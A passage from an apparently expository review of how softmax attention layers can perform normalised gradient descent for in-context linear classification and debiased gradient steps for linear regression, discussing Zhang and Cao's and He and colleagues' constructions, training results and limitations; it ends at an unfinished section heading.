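The second term is the same for every example, so softmax cancels it. The scores that the context tokens use for their own updates also change only by a shared constant. Zhang and Cao prove by induction that this pattern holds at every depth. The query token follows the path of normalised gradient descent from its own starting point, while every context token carries a copy of the path that starts at zero.

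The mask prevents all tokens from attending to the query token. Without it, the query token would attend to itself with a score of $\theta^\top A_2\theta$. Its value is zero because its top half is zero, so the update direction would not change, but the token would take up some of the weight. If $A_2=0$, the update in a single layer becomes

$$\alpha\,\frac{\sum_i e^{-\theta^\top z_i}z_i}{1+\sum_j e^{-\theta^\top z_j}}.$$

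Without the mask, the query token in the worked example would take 20% of the weight and shorten the step by a fifth. The effect grows as the classifier improves. Once the total loss is far below 1, the 1 dominates the denominator and the layer takes nearly a plain gradient step, which shrinks along with the loss. The mask thus preserves the normalisation where it makes the most difference, and it also allows $A_2$ to be arbitrary.

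Zhang and Cao also allow the upper right block of $W$ to be $-\beta I$ for any positive $\beta$. The scores are then $-\beta\,\theta^\top z_i$, and the layer takes an exact normalised step on the loss for rescaled inputs $\beta x_i$, with a step size of $\alpha/\beta$. The step size is divided by $\beta$ because the gradient of the rescaled loss contains an extra factor of $\beta$ that the layer's output lacks.

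Rescaling changes the update direction. In the worked example, $\beta=2$ raises the weight of the third example from 0.665 to 0.867 and turns the direction to $(-0.851,\,1)$. A very large $\beta$ puts almost all the weight on the example with the lowest margin, while a $\beta$ close to zero gives a plain average. The freedom to choose $\beta$ matters for trained layers, whose $\beta$ comes close to 1 but does not reach it.

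### Two meanings of "normalised"

Many texts use "normalised gradient descent" for a method that divides the gradient by its own length, so that every step has the same length. Zhang and Cao divide by the loss, as is common in the theory of classification. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, use both versions and show how they are related. Suppose that some linear classifier gets every example right and that no input is longer than 1. Let $\gamma$ be the largest value that the smallest margin can reach when $\theta$ has length 1. Then for the exponential loss

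$$\gamma L(\theta)\;\le\;\|\nabla L(\theta)\|\;\le\;L(\theta).$$

Dividing the gradient by the loss therefore gives a step between $\gamma\alpha$ and $\alpha$ long. Dividing it by its own length gives a step in the same direction, with length exactly $\alpha$. In the worked example, $\gamma$ is 1 and the longest input has length $\sqrt2$, so the upper bound on the gradient's length becomes $\sqrt2\,L$. The layer, which divides by the loss, moves $\theta$ by 0.577, while dividing by the gradient's length would move it by 0.5.

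The lower bound fails when no linear classifier separates the examples. If the loss then has a minimum at some finite $\theta$, the weighted mean of the examples' pulls is zero there. Steps divided by the loss therefore shrink near this point, whereas steps divided by the gradient's length jump back and forth across it unless the step size is reduced.

Both versions address the way plain gradient descent slows down on separable data, where its steps shrink as the loss falls even though the direction of the classifier can still be far from the best one. Dividing by the loss is equivalent to using plain gradient descent with a step size of $\alpha/L(\theta)$, which Ji and Telgarsky call "extremely aggressive" because it eventually grows exponentially. Nacson and colleagues also tried the version that divides by length on a small neural network for recognising handwritten digits, where it reached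 a test error of 1.4%, against 1.91% for plain gradient descent.

A transformer could use either version. Zhang and Cao note that adding RMSNorm-type layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, can turn their update into the one that divides by the gradient's length. In the kernel interpretation by Dragutinović and colleagues, the softmax denominator plays a related role by producing a step size that varies with the context.

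### Why the exponential loss fits, and what breaks

If a classification loss is a sum of terms $\ell(m_i)$, where $m_i=\theta^\top z_i$ is the margin, its negative gradient weights each signed example $z_i$ by $-\ell'(m_i)$. A softmax layer with scores $-\beta m_i$ weights $z_i$ in proportion to $e^{-\beta m_i}$. The two directions agree on every dataset only if $-\ell'(m)$ is proportional to $e^{-\beta m}$, so $\ell(m)$ must be $e^{-\beta m}$ up to a constant factor and an added constant.

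The first property makes the update direction exact. The exponential function also equals its own derivative, so the softmax denominator, which sums the sizes of the derivatives, is exactly the total loss.

The logistic loss weights an example by $1/(1+e^{m})$. In the worked example these weights are 0.27, 0.5 and 0.73. Scaled to sum to one, they give the direction $(-0.308,\,1)$, about 13 degrees from the layer's direction. The two weightings differ more on badly misclassified examples. When a margin falls from $-1$ to $-5$, the exponential weight before normalisation grows 55-fold, but the logistic weight grows by only a third. A single mislabelled example can therefore dominate the softmax update in a way it cannot dominate a logistic step.

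The two weights are nearly equal at large positive margins, so the layer approximates a logistic step well once the classifier gets every example right by a large margin. The normalisation still differs slightly. Ji and Telgarsky define corresponding weights for the logistic loss and prove that they sum to between 1 and 2 once the total loss is at most $\log 2$, whereas the weights for the exponential loss always sum to 1.

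*Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024) studies attention that replaces softmax with the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-s})$, applied to each score $s$ separately. With the score $-m_i$ and no added bias, the sigmoid equals the logistic weight, so Zhang and Cao's two matrices would produce an unnormalised gradient step on the logistic loss.

When the labels are $\pm1$, the squared error weights each signed example by $1-m_i$, where $m_i$ is its margin. An example with margin 3 gets a weight of $-2$, because the squared error penalises a prediction that overshoots the label even when it is on the correct side. A single softmax head cannot give examples weights of opposite sign, but two heads can if the model subtracts one head's output from the other's. *Transformers with Signatures* (2026) uses two masked softmax heads to approximate a squared-loss step to within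 any chosen tolerance. This fits the finding of von Oswald and colleagues that a trained softmax layer did much better on regression with two heads than with one.

**Unsigned tokens.** If the context tokens contain $x_i$ in place of $y_ix_i$, the calculation doesn't use the labels, and the layer treats every example as positive. In the worked example, its direction becomes $(0.424,\,0.576)$. The loss still falls to 1.16 for these labels, but the layer would take the same step if all three were reversed, and the loss would then rise from 1.36 to 2.07.

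Supplying the label as a separate entry of the token does not solve the problem by itself. A score multiplies entries of one token by entries of another, so it cannot multiply the label of an example by the input of the same example. Something must form this product before the attention layer. Zhang and Cao show that a small network can do so exactly if no entry of $x$ is larger in size than some number $M$. For a single coordinate $x$ it computes

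$$r(x+My-M)-r(-x+My-M)-r(x-My-M)+r(-x-My-M),$$

where $r(t)=\max(0,t)$ is the ReLU function. If $y=1$, the last two terms are zero and the first two give $r(x)-r(-x)=x$. If $y=-1$, the first two vanish and the last two give $-x$. Zhang and Cao call this network an embedding layer, but it has the form of a feed-forward layer, so the full construction needs more than attention when the data arrive in the usual format.

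If the upper right block of $W$ is mistakenly set to $I$ instead of $-I$, the scores equal the margins and the layer attends most to the examples with the largest margins. The weights in the worked example reverse to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the direction becomes $(0.575,\,1)$. The loss still falls at first, to 0.99, because all three signed examples have a positive second coordinate. But the layer is now increasing a smoothed version of the largest margin. The third example stays misclassified no matter how many times the step is repeated, and its margin levels off near $-0.3$.

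### The alternative with ReLU attention

An earlier construction covers a much wider range of losses but is only approximate. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) replace softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and divides each result by the number of tokens to get the token's weight. Each token contains an input, its label, a copy of the current weight vector $w$ and some constants, so the score can be any linear combination of the prediction $w^\top x_i$, the label $y_i$ and a constant. One head multiplies the positive part of this score by $x_i$ and adds up the results.

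Several heads together weight each $x_i$ by a sum of ReLU functions, which is piecewise linear. For the squared error, two heads give an exact step, because the required weight is the prediction error $t=w^\top x_i-y_i$, and $t=r(t)-r(-t)$, where $r$ is the ReLU function. The derivative of the logistic loss is a smooth curve, so a sum of ReLU functions can only approximate it. Bai and colleagues prove that a number of heads of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, is enough for error $\varepsilon$, so halving the error may take four times as many heads. To get near-optimal accuracy from $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions, their theorem allows up to about $d^3N$ heads per layer.

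Zhang and Cao need one head and incur no error, which they present as an advantage, but the comparison somewhat overstates it. The figure of $1/\varepsilon^2$ heads is an upper bound from a general theorem about smooth functions, so fewer might suffice. The curve for the logistic loss depends on a single variable, and the error of a piecewise linear approximation to such a curve falls with the square of the number of pieces. A construction tailored to it could therefore need only on the order of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ heads. The two results also concern different losses. Bai and colleagues can handle any convex loss whose derivative is well approximated by ReLU functions, and they show that errors from successive layers add up only linearly.

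The choice between ReLU and softmax affects which optimisation step an attention layer performs. Bai and colleagues chose ReLU for technical convenience and write that this "does not affect the essence of our study", but it matters here. ReLU weights can all shrink together as the classifier improves, so the layer takes plain gradient steps. Softmax weights always sum to one, so a single head takes a normalised gradient step.

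Using many softmax heads can overcome this limit. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) proves that they can imitate ReLU-like functions and so approximate gradient descent on convex losses. This extends the result of Bai and colleagues to standard attention. The exact match with a single head still holds only for the exponential loss.

### A classifier stored in a token

The construction uses a standard attention layer, which is its least artificial feature. Zhang and Cao add that the theorem still holds with feed-forward layers, gates and positional encodings, because one can choose their parameters to leave the result unchanged. The input format is further from ordinary practice, since a normal prompt contains examples and a question but no weight vector.

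The input needs a token that already contains a classifier only if the classifier starts at a non-zero value. If it starts at zero, the last column of the input is blank and only gives the layer space to write in. That column is unnecessary, because the context tokens carry the same sequence of classifiers in their bottom halves. The model still needs spare space in each token, about as much as the data take up, and attention matrices that keep the two halves separate.

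The format also has a precedent in work on linear attention. Huang and colleagues put the weight vector and a constant 1 in a final token, and store each regression example's input and answer in separate entries. Because the constant multiplies the answer, the score can be the prediction error $w^\top x_i-y_i$. With $x_i$ as the value, the layer takes an exact gradient step on the squared error from any starting point. When the weight vector starts at zero, the best single layer takes one step of the same size that Ahn and colleagues found for layers that predict an answer directly.

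A more serious gap is that, once it has the weight vector $\theta$, the model still has to compute the sign of $\theta^\top x_q$ to label a new input $x_q$. Bai and colleagues add a final attention layer with two heads to compute the corresponding product. Softmax attention could find the sign if a token containing $x_q$ attended only to the classifier's token and a blank token, with scores $\theta^\top x_q$ and 0 respectively. The classifier's token would then get more than half the weight exactly when the predicted label is $+1$.

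The least-squares construction needs no such read-out because it returns the prediction directly. A softmax head has only one score for each pair of tokens, and Zhang and Cao's construction uses that score to measure the loss instead of similarity to a query input. The value must then supply the whole signed example, so the layer outputs a change to the classifier rather than a prediction.

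## Whether training finds the classification layer, and what happens when it is repeated

A softmax layer can take a normalised gradient step, but that does not guarantee that training will produce such a layer. In the second half of their paper, Zhang and Cao train a single layer to imitate one step of plain gradient descent, prove that its matrices approach the constructed form, and then apply the trained layer many times in a row.

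### The training problem

For every training prompt, Zhang and Cao draw a true classifier $\theta^*$ and a starting classifier $\theta_0$ independently and uniformly from all unit vectors. They draw $n$ inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $d$ coordinates. The label of $x_i$ is the sign of $x_i^\top\theta^*$, so the linear classifier $\theta^*$ labels every input in its prompt correctly.

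The target is one plain gradient step on the exponential loss,

$$\theta_{\text{GD}}=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla L(\theta_0),$$

and the training loss is the expected squared distance between this target and the classifier that the layer returns. Zhang and Cao call the algorithm behind the target the teacher. They minimise the training loss by gradient descent on the KQ matrix $W$ and the OV matrix $V$, with every entry starting at zero. The set-up resembles that of Huang and colleagues for regression. Zhang and Cao deliberately chose a plain step as the target, to see whether the layer would learn the normalised step anyway.

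### Two matrices, two numbers

In 20 dimensions the two matrices have 3,200 entries between them. Zhang and Cao prove that throughout training they nevertheless keep the form

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\C_1I&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}0&-C_2I\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

so that only the numbers $C_1$ and $C_2$ change. Six of the eight blocks stay at zero because they cannot affect the output. They either multiply the empty half of a token or write to a part of the query token that the training loss ignores. The other two blocks stay proportional to the identity because the random classifiers and inputs favour no direction over any other.

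The gradient for $C_2$ contains $C_1$ as a factor, so only $C_1$ moves in the first training step. The layer first averages all the signed examples equally, and only later gives more weight to those the current classifier handles badly.

The main training theorem concerns where the two numbers end up. It assumes that the prompt length $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, that the learning rate used in training is at most of order $1/n$, and that $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ are bounded. Under these conditions $C_1$ stays between 0 and $2\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$, and $C_2$ between 0 and 2. The training loss has a single local minimum in this region, within a distance of order $1/d$ of

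$$C_1=\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2},\qquad C_2=1.$$

Training converges to it at a linear rate, so the excess loss shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step. This percentage is proportional to $1/d$, so training takes longer in higher dimensions. $C_2$ acts as the scale $\beta$ described earlier, so the trained layer still takes exact normalised steps even though $C_2$ is not exactly 1.

For long prompts in many dimensions, a short calculation gives both values. Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so $\theta^*$ and $\theta_0$ can serve as separate axes. Along $\theta^*$, every signed example has a positive coordinate, with mean $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Along $\theta_0$, the coordinates are normal with mean 0, but the attention weights favour negative values and shift the mean to $-C_2\sigma^2$. All other directions average out, so the layer changes the classifier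 by about

$$C_1\left(\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\theta^*-C_2\,\sigma^2\,\theta_0\right).$$

The plain gradient weights the examples in the same way with $C_2=1$, and then multiplies their weighted mean by the current loss. The teacher therefore changes the classifier by about

$$\alpha L(\theta_0)\left(\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\theta^*-\sigma^2\,\theta_0\right).$$

The two agree if $C_2=1$ and $C_1=\alpha L(\theta_0)$.

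The factor $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ is the expected value of $L(\theta_0)$. Since $\theta^*$ is random, each input is equally likely to get either label, whatever $\theta_0$ is. The margin $m$ of an example under $\theta_0$ is then normal with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, so the mean of $e^{-m}$ is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, which is about 1.65 for $\sigma=1$.

### Single-layer experiments

The written proof covers less than the theorem's wording suggests, because it uses $\alpha\le1$ and $\sigma^2\le1/(2\pi)$, which limits $\sigma$ to about 0.4. Zhang and Cao's experiments use $\sigma=1$, so they test whether the result extends beyond the proof. The prompts have 60, 100 and 150 examples in 20, 25 and 30 dimensions respectively, so the number of examples is always about a sixth of $d^2$. Every training step uses 400 new prompts and a learning rate of 0.1. Each size has one run with $\alpha=0.5$ and one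 with $\alpha=1$.

In all six runs the training loss fell close to zero, more slowly in higher dimensions. Heat maps of the trained matrices show that the lower left block of $V$ and the upper right block of $W$ are almost proportional to the identity, with the predicted signs. The other blocks are close to zero, as expected, since training on this loss cannot change them. $C_1$ and $C_2$ end near their predicted values, $(0.82,\,1)$ for $\alpha=0.5$ and $(1.65,\,1)$ for $\alpha=1$.

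The update formulas in the proof suggest why such short prompts suffice. Their main correction for short prompts is proportional to $d/n$, here between a fifth and a third. At the predicted point, this correction is the same for the layer's output and the target, so it cancels.

### How far the layer departs from its teacher

Zhang and Cao emphasise that the layer performs normalised gradient descent although its teacher performs plain gradient descent. They conclude that transformers are "not merely algorithm imitators" and may discover mechanisms that differ from the supervising algorithm. The two algorithms do differ, but the experiment gives little evidence of discovery.

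One reason is that softmax attention with fixed matrices cannot produce a plain gradient step, so training could not have found one. The use of softmax had already determined which algorithm the layer would perform, and training only set the step size and the scale.

The algorithms are also hard to tell apart on the training prompts. From the same starting point, their steps differ only in length, by the factor $L(\theta_0)$. If this loss were the same for every prompt, a plain step of size $\alpha$ would be identical to a normalised step of size $\alpha L(\theta_0)$. Under the theorem's assumptions, the relative spread of the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, so the loss is nearly constant across prompts in high dimensions. In the experiments, the standard deviation of the loss works out at about 24% of its mean for $d=20$ and 18% for $d=30$. The layer cannot reproduce this variation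 in step length, so its training loss cannot reach zero, but it can match the teacher's average step length.

The trained layer therefore imitates its teacher about as closely as softmax allows. The remaining difference between them matters mainly outside the training distribution, where the loss can become very small and the teacher's steps would shrink with it.

Training with initial classifiers of different lengths would have distinguished the algorithms. With $\sigma=1$, the expected loss is 1.65 at length 1 but about 90 at length 3, so the teacher's multiplier would vary more than fiftyfold. No softmax layer of this form could fit these targets. Testing whether training tends to produce normalised steps would require a layer that can express both normalised and unnormalised steps.

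### Repeating the layer

Zhang and Cao then apply the trained layer $L$ times. In the resulting looped transformer, the query token follows $L$ steps of normalised gradient descent. This relies on starting training from zero. From a random start, the blocks that do not affect the single-layer loss would keep their random values. When the layer is repeated, some of these blocks would overwrite the examples or mix the context tokens' copies of the classifier into the update.

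Many classifiers usually separate the examples of one prompt. The maximum-margin classifier is the vector of length 1 whose smallest margin is as large as possible, so its boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example. Support vector machines compute the same classifier. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that plain gradient descent on losses such as the exponential or logistic loss approaches this classifier's direction, even though maximising the margin is not an explicit objective. Once all the margins are positive, the trained classifier keeps growing in length, and the differences between its margins grow too. The examples with the smallest margins then contribute almost all of the gradient. In the softmax layer, these examples receive almost all the attention.

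Normalisation makes convergence much faster without changing the limit. Ji and Telgarsky proved that after $t$ normalised steps of constant size, the direction is within order $\log n/t$ of the maximum-margin direction. For plain gradient descent with a constant step size, the bound is of order $\log n/\log t$. They also constructed data for which neither bound can be improved by more than a constant factor. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many normalised steps, whereas with plain gradient descent the number of steps must be roughly squared.

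The three signed examples used earlier, $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, show the difference. Their maximum-margin direction is $(0,1)$. Starting from $\theta=(1,0)$ with a step size of 0.5, ten normalised steps lead to about $(0.02,\,5)$, which is 0.2 degrees from that direction. Ten plain steps lead to about $(0.25,\,1.96)$, which is 7.4 degrees from it.

Combining the theorem of Ji and Telgarsky with their own construction, Zhang and Cao obtain

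$$\left\|\frac{\theta_L}{\|\theta_L\|}-\theta_{\text{SVM}}\right\|\le O\!\left(\frac{\log n}{\alpha L}\right),$$

where $\theta_{\text{SVM}}$ is the maximum-margin classifier and $\alpha$ now stands for the layer's step size. A looped transformer suits this theorem because its layers share one step size. In an earlier analysis, Nacson and colleagues let the normalised steps shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$ and obtained the slower rate $\log t/\sqrt t$.

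Zhang and Cao compare their rate with $\log\log L/\log L$ for plain gradient descent, which they apply to the ReLU construction of Bai and colleagues. This slightly understates how fast plain gradient descent converges, because Soudry and colleagues need the extra $\log\log$ factor only for exceptional datasets and prove a rate of $1/\log L$ for almost all others. The gap between $1/L$ and $1/\log L$ is still very large.

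The bound also depends on conditions that its short form omits. Ji and Telgarsky assume inputs of length at most 1. For longer inputs, rescaling their limit on the step size gives the condition that the step size times the squared length of the longest input be at most 1. Standard normal inputs in 20 dimensions have a mean squared length of 20, so the step size would have to be about 0.05 or less. The trained layers take steps of about 0.82 or 1.65, so the theorem does not cover them, although they converge in the experiments.

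The hidden constant also depends on the prompt. Ji and Telgarsky show that after $t$ steps with the largest step size their theorem allows, the smallest margin of the classifier, rescaled to length 1, is at most $(\log n+1)/(\gamma t)$ below its best possible value $\gamma$. Adding examples to a prompt can lower $\gamma$ but never raise it, so longer prompts may need more extra layers than the factor $\log n$ suggests.

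Faster methods than normalised gradient descent are also known for this problem. *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration* (2021) adds momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the next one, and reaches a rate of about $1/t^2$. *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling* (2023) gives a method that converges exponentially fast.

### Accuracy on new kinds of input

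The maximum-margin classifier is only an estimate of the true classifier $\theta^*$, since the prompt contains a limited number of examples. Zhang and Cao therefore add a statistical error to the optimisation error. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the prompt, they prove

$$\left\|\frac{\theta_L}{\|\theta_L\|}-\theta^*\right\|\le O\!\left(\frac{\log n}{\alpha L}+\frac{d\log\rho}{n}\right),$$

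where $\rho$ is the largest of $n$, $d$, $1/\delta$ and the inverse of the smallest variance of the inputs in any direction. The inputs no longer need to be normal. They can follow any distribution with mean zero, a positive variance in every direction and a density whose logarithm is concave, which includes many Laplace and uniform distributions.

To bound the second term, Zhang and Cao bound the probability that a bad classifier fits the whole prompt. A classifier that disagrees with $\theta^*$ on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs gets all $n$ examples right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-n\varepsilon}$. There are infinitely many classifiers, but each is close to a point on a finite grid on the unit sphere, whose size grows exponentially with $d$. For $\varepsilon$ above about $d/n$, up to logarithms, this probability multiplied by the size of the grid is small, so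 probably no bad classifier on the grid fits all the examples. The maximum-margin classifier has enough room around its boundary that a nearby grid point fits the examples too.

This second term matches a known lower limit on the error from $n$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. The stated bound implies that a depth of order $n/d$, again up to logarithmic factors, makes the first term no larger than the second. A plain-gradient model would need a depth exponential in $n/d$ to do the same.

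The result applies to new distributions because the layer takes a normalised gradient step on any prompt, and repeated steps approach the maximum-margin classifier whatever distribution the examples came from. Training only supplies a reasonable step size. The trained linear-attention layer for regression failed on large inputs, but softmax limits the length of each step.

In their tests, Zhang and Cao draw the entries of each input from a standard normal distribution, a Laplace distribution or a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, then multiply the input by a random positive definite matrix. The prompts have 500 examples in 20 or 30 dimensions. In every case, the distance to the true classifier falls to a small value as the number of layers grows. The looped model consistently stays very close to normalised gradient descent and performs better than plain gradient descent. The theorem requires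 inputs with mean zero, so it does not cover the uniform inputs, whose coordinates each have a mean of one half before the multiplication. The model also works on these inputs.

Zhang and Cao also compare a hand-built 30-layer model with normalised gradient descent on real data. One task is to separate images of the digits 1 and 2, and the other is to separate positive from negative sentences in a standard sentiment dataset. Other networks first convert each image or sentence into 20 numbers. The directions of the two classifiers are almost identical at every layer. The equality holds for any set of examples, so the result confirms the calculation but provides no evidence that training on images or text would produce such a layer.

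### Training all the layers together

In the last experiment, Zhang and Cao train looped transformers with 5, 10 and 20 layers from scratch. The training loss is the squared distance between the final direction and the true classifier $\theta^*$, so the target no longer comes from an optimisation algorithm. Each prompt has 60 examples in 20 dimensions, and the inputs are normally distributed with a randomly generated covariance.

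Deeper models reach a lower loss and do so sooner. The matrices of the 20-layer model show the same block pattern as the construction. This match is stronger evidence than in the single-layer experiment, because the lower halves of the context tokens are no longer empty after the first layer, so blocks that previously had no effect can now change the result. The input format still favours this solution, because it supplies examples already multiplied by their labels and a separate place for the classifier.

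Zhang and Cao have no theorem for this joint training, and they list this as a limitation. Their theory covers only linear classification with the exponential loss. It also does not show how feed-forward layers, gates or positional encodings would interact with the construction during training.

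## Softmax attention on linear regression with one head, two heads and long prompts

One softmax head can match a gradient step exactly for the exponential loss, but not for the squared error. A softmax layer can still come very close to a gradient step on linear regression. It can do this with two heads, by keeping the scores small and subtracting one head's output from the other's, or with one head, if the prompt is long and its inputs follow a normal distribution.

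### The first trials

Von Oswald and colleagues repeated their single-layer experiment with softmax attention instead of linear attention. One head could not match the loss of a gradient step with any learning rate or initial weights they tried, and the model it fitted to each prompt agreed much less closely with the one from gradient descent. Adding a second head brought the loss considerably closer and improved the agreement, but the match was still less precise than with linear attention.

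Their explanation starts from the approximation $e^s\approx1+s$ for small scores. A softmax weight is then roughly a constant plus the score, whereas linear attention uses the score alone. The constant adds an unwanted term to the output, which a second head can subtract. The trained weights matched this explanation. When the researchers multiplied each head's KQ matrix by the factor that the head applies to the answers, the off-diagonal entries of the two heads were almost exactly opposite, so the sum of the two matrices was nearly diagonal, as in the construction for linear attention.

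Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, also weakened the match, and adding heads did little to restore it. Von Oswald and colleagues speculated that such mismatches become negligible in deep and wide networks.

### Two numbers per head

He et al. worked out what trained softmax heads compute on this task. Each prompt has 40 examples in five dimensions, with standard normal inputs and noise of variance 0.1 in the answers. The true weights have variance 1/5 in each coordinate, so the noiseless answers have variance 1. The team trained all the matrices of a single softmax layer from ordinary random starting values, for 500,000 steps of 256 prompts each.

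Whatever the number of heads, training left only two numbers per head that affect the prediction. The part of the KQ matrix that compares inputs became a multiple $\omega$ of the identity. The OV matrix read out only the answers and multiplied them by a number $\mu$. A layer with heads $h=1,\dots,H$ therefore predicts

$$\hat y_q=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mu_h\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^{(h)}y_i,\qquad a_i^{(h)}=\frac{e^{\omega_h x_i^\top x_q}}{\sum_j e^{\omega_h x_j^\top x_q}}.$$

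Each head is a kernel regressor: it outputs a weighted average of the answers, which the layer multiplies by $\mu_h$. A layer with one head learned $\omega\approx0.52$ and $\mu\approx1.42$, so it increases that average by about 42%.

Training with two heads produced a different solution. One head had $\omega\approx0.13$ and $\mu\approx3.5$, and the other had the same values with both signs reversed. The positive head gives slightly more weight to examples that resemble the query, and the negative head gives slightly more to those that do not. The layer subtracts the negative head's weighted average from the positive head's and multiplies the difference by 3.5.

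Layers with two or more heads all computed nearly the same prediction, so adding heads beyond the second made little difference. In one run with four heads, one head was positive and two were negative, and the $\mu$ values of the two negative heads added up to about $-3.5$. The fourth was a dummy head, with both numbers close to zero. Dummy heads appeared in some runs with three or four heads and not in others, depending on the random start.

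### How two heads produce a gradient step

Write $s_i=x_i^\top x_q$ for the inner product of an example with the query, and $\bar s$, $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the averages of $s_i$, $x_i$ and $y_i$ over the prompt. If $\omega s_i$ is small for every example, then $e^{\omega s_i}\approx1+\omega s_i$. The softmax denominator is about $n(1+\omega\bar s)$, and dividing by it gives

$$a_i\approx\frac1n\bigl(1+\omega(s_i-\bar s)\bigr).$$

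Von Oswald and colleagues had treated the denominator as a constant factor. He and colleagues kept it in the expansion, which is where the $-\bar s$ comes from. The positive head then outputs

$$\mu\,\bar y+\frac{\mu\omega}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,(s_i-\bar s).$$

In the negative head, $\mu$ and $\omega$ both change sign. The first term becomes $-\mu\bar y$, while the second stays the same because it contains the product $\mu\omega$. When the layer adds the two heads, the mean answer cancels and the rest doubles:

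$$\hat y_q\approx\frac{2\mu\omega}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,(x_i-\bar x)^\top x_q.$$

This is the prediction after one gradient step from zero on the squared error, with step size $\eta=2\mu\omega$ and the mean input subtracted from every input. He et al. call it debiased gradient descent. The sum divided by $n$ is also the sample covariance between the answers and the inner products $s_i$.

Suppose three examples have inner products 1, 0 and $-1$ with the query, and answers 2, 1 and 0. Let $\omega=0.1$ and $\mu=5$, which makes the step size 1. The positive head's weighted average is 1.0666 and the negative head's is 0.9334. The two heads' combined output is five times the difference, or 0.666, while the exact gradient step gives $\frac13(2\cdot1+1\cdot0+0\cdot(-1))=0.667$. A single head with $\omega=0.1$ and $\mu=10$ has the same step size but returns 10.67, because it also multiplies the mean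 answer of 1 by 10.

Subtracting the mean input is unavoidable with softmax, because adding the same vector to every context input changes all the scores for a query by the same amount and leaves the weights unchanged. If the inner products in the example were 2, 1 and 0, a plain gradient step would predict 1.667, but the two heads would still return 0.666. For inputs that average close to zero, the plain and debiased steps are nearly the same.

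The approximation is better than the first-order expansion suggests. The terms in $\omega^2$ have the same sign in both weighted averages, so they cancel along with the mean answer. With $\omega=0.5$ and $\mu=1$, the two heads in the example return 0.640. Making $\omega$ five times larger raises the error from 0.0011 to 0.026, about 24-fold, which is close to the 25-fold increase expected if the error grows as $\omega^2$. He and colleagues prove a looser bound, proportional to $\omega d$ up to logarithmic factors, which also implies that the layer approaches the debiased step as $\omega$ goes to zero with $\mu\omega$ fixed.

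### Why training finds opposite heads

He and colleagues explain the trained values with an approximate formula for the training loss, which becomes accurate for long prompts. Apart from the noise in the query's own answer, and with $\sigma^2$ for the noise variance, it is

$$\Bigl(1-\sum_h\mu_h\omega_h\Bigr)^2+\frac{1+\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{d^k}{k!}\Bigl(\sum_h\mu_h\omega_h^k\Bigr)^2.$$

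The first part is the error from a step that is too short or too long on average. The second is the variance from having only $n$ examples. Its $k=0$ term is the square of the sum of the $\mu_h$, which vanishes if the $\mu_h$ of the positive and negative heads cancel. If all the $\omega_h$ also have the same size, the terms for $k=2,4,\dots$ vanish too. The $k=1$ term must remain, because it contains the same sum that has to be close to 1 for the first part to be small. The terms for $k=3,5,\dots$ shrink if $\omega$ decreases and $\mu$ increases with $\mu\omega$ fixed.

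Under the formula, it is therefore best to have two balanced groups of heads with $\omega$ as close to zero as possible. In training, $\omega$ first rose and then fell, while $\mu$ kept growing. The size of $\omega$ settled near 0.13 instead of zero, and He and colleagues attribute the exact value to details such as the learning rate and the number of steps. Reducing it further would also have gained almost nothing, because at 0.13 the terms for $k=3,5,\dots$ add only about 0.1% to the variance.

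The best step size under this formula is

$$\eta^*=\frac{1}{1+(1+\sigma^2)\,d/n},$$

which is 0.879 here. The trained pair had a step size of 0.887. The optimality theorem covers only the approximate loss and only heads whose $\omega$ values have equal size, so it does not prove that training on the true loss must end there. The experiments supply that part of the evidence, and they started from random weights in all the matrices.

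The exponential function itself does not matter much. He et al. replaced it with $1+Cx$, $(1+Cx)^2$ and $1+\tanh x$, while still dividing by the sum. Training again produced a positive and a negative head, with step sizes between 0.88 and 1.01 and errors close to those of gradient descent. Like the exponential, these functions are nearly linear around zero.

### Test error and prompts of other lengths

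On new prompts, two heads predicted better than one, and the error with two heads was almost identical to that of plain and debiased gradient descent. For the set-up above, the expected squared error beyond the noise is, in theory, 0.140 for the best plain step and 0.143 for the best debiased step, so the two should be hard to distinguish.

He and colleagues also describe the result as nearly optimal "up to a proportional factor", but that factor can be large. Their theorem compares the debiased step with ridge regression, the best possible predictor, when $n$ and $d$ are large. At the noise level and ratio of dimensions to examples used here, it allows the total error to be about 2.1 times the optimum. That total includes noise that no method can remove. Excluding this noise, ridge regression has an error of about 0.015, roughly a tenth of the error after one gradient step. As the noise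 goes to zero, the theorem's bound grows without limit.

He et al. trained attention layers on prompts of 40 examples and tested them on prompts of 10 to 100. The error of the softmax layers, with one head or several, kept falling as the prompts grew. Linear attention got worse beyond 40 examples because its parameters contain a fixed factor of about $1/40$, so doubling the prompt doubles the step. With 80 examples, a linear layer tuned for 40 takes a step of size 1.72 instead of 0.86, and its excess error (the expected error beyond the noise) rises from 0.14 to 0.76. Two softmax heads average over however many examples they are given, so their step size stays at 0.887 and their excess error falls to about 0.08. A linear layer that divided by the actual number of examples would also avoid this problem.

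### Correlated inputs and several answers

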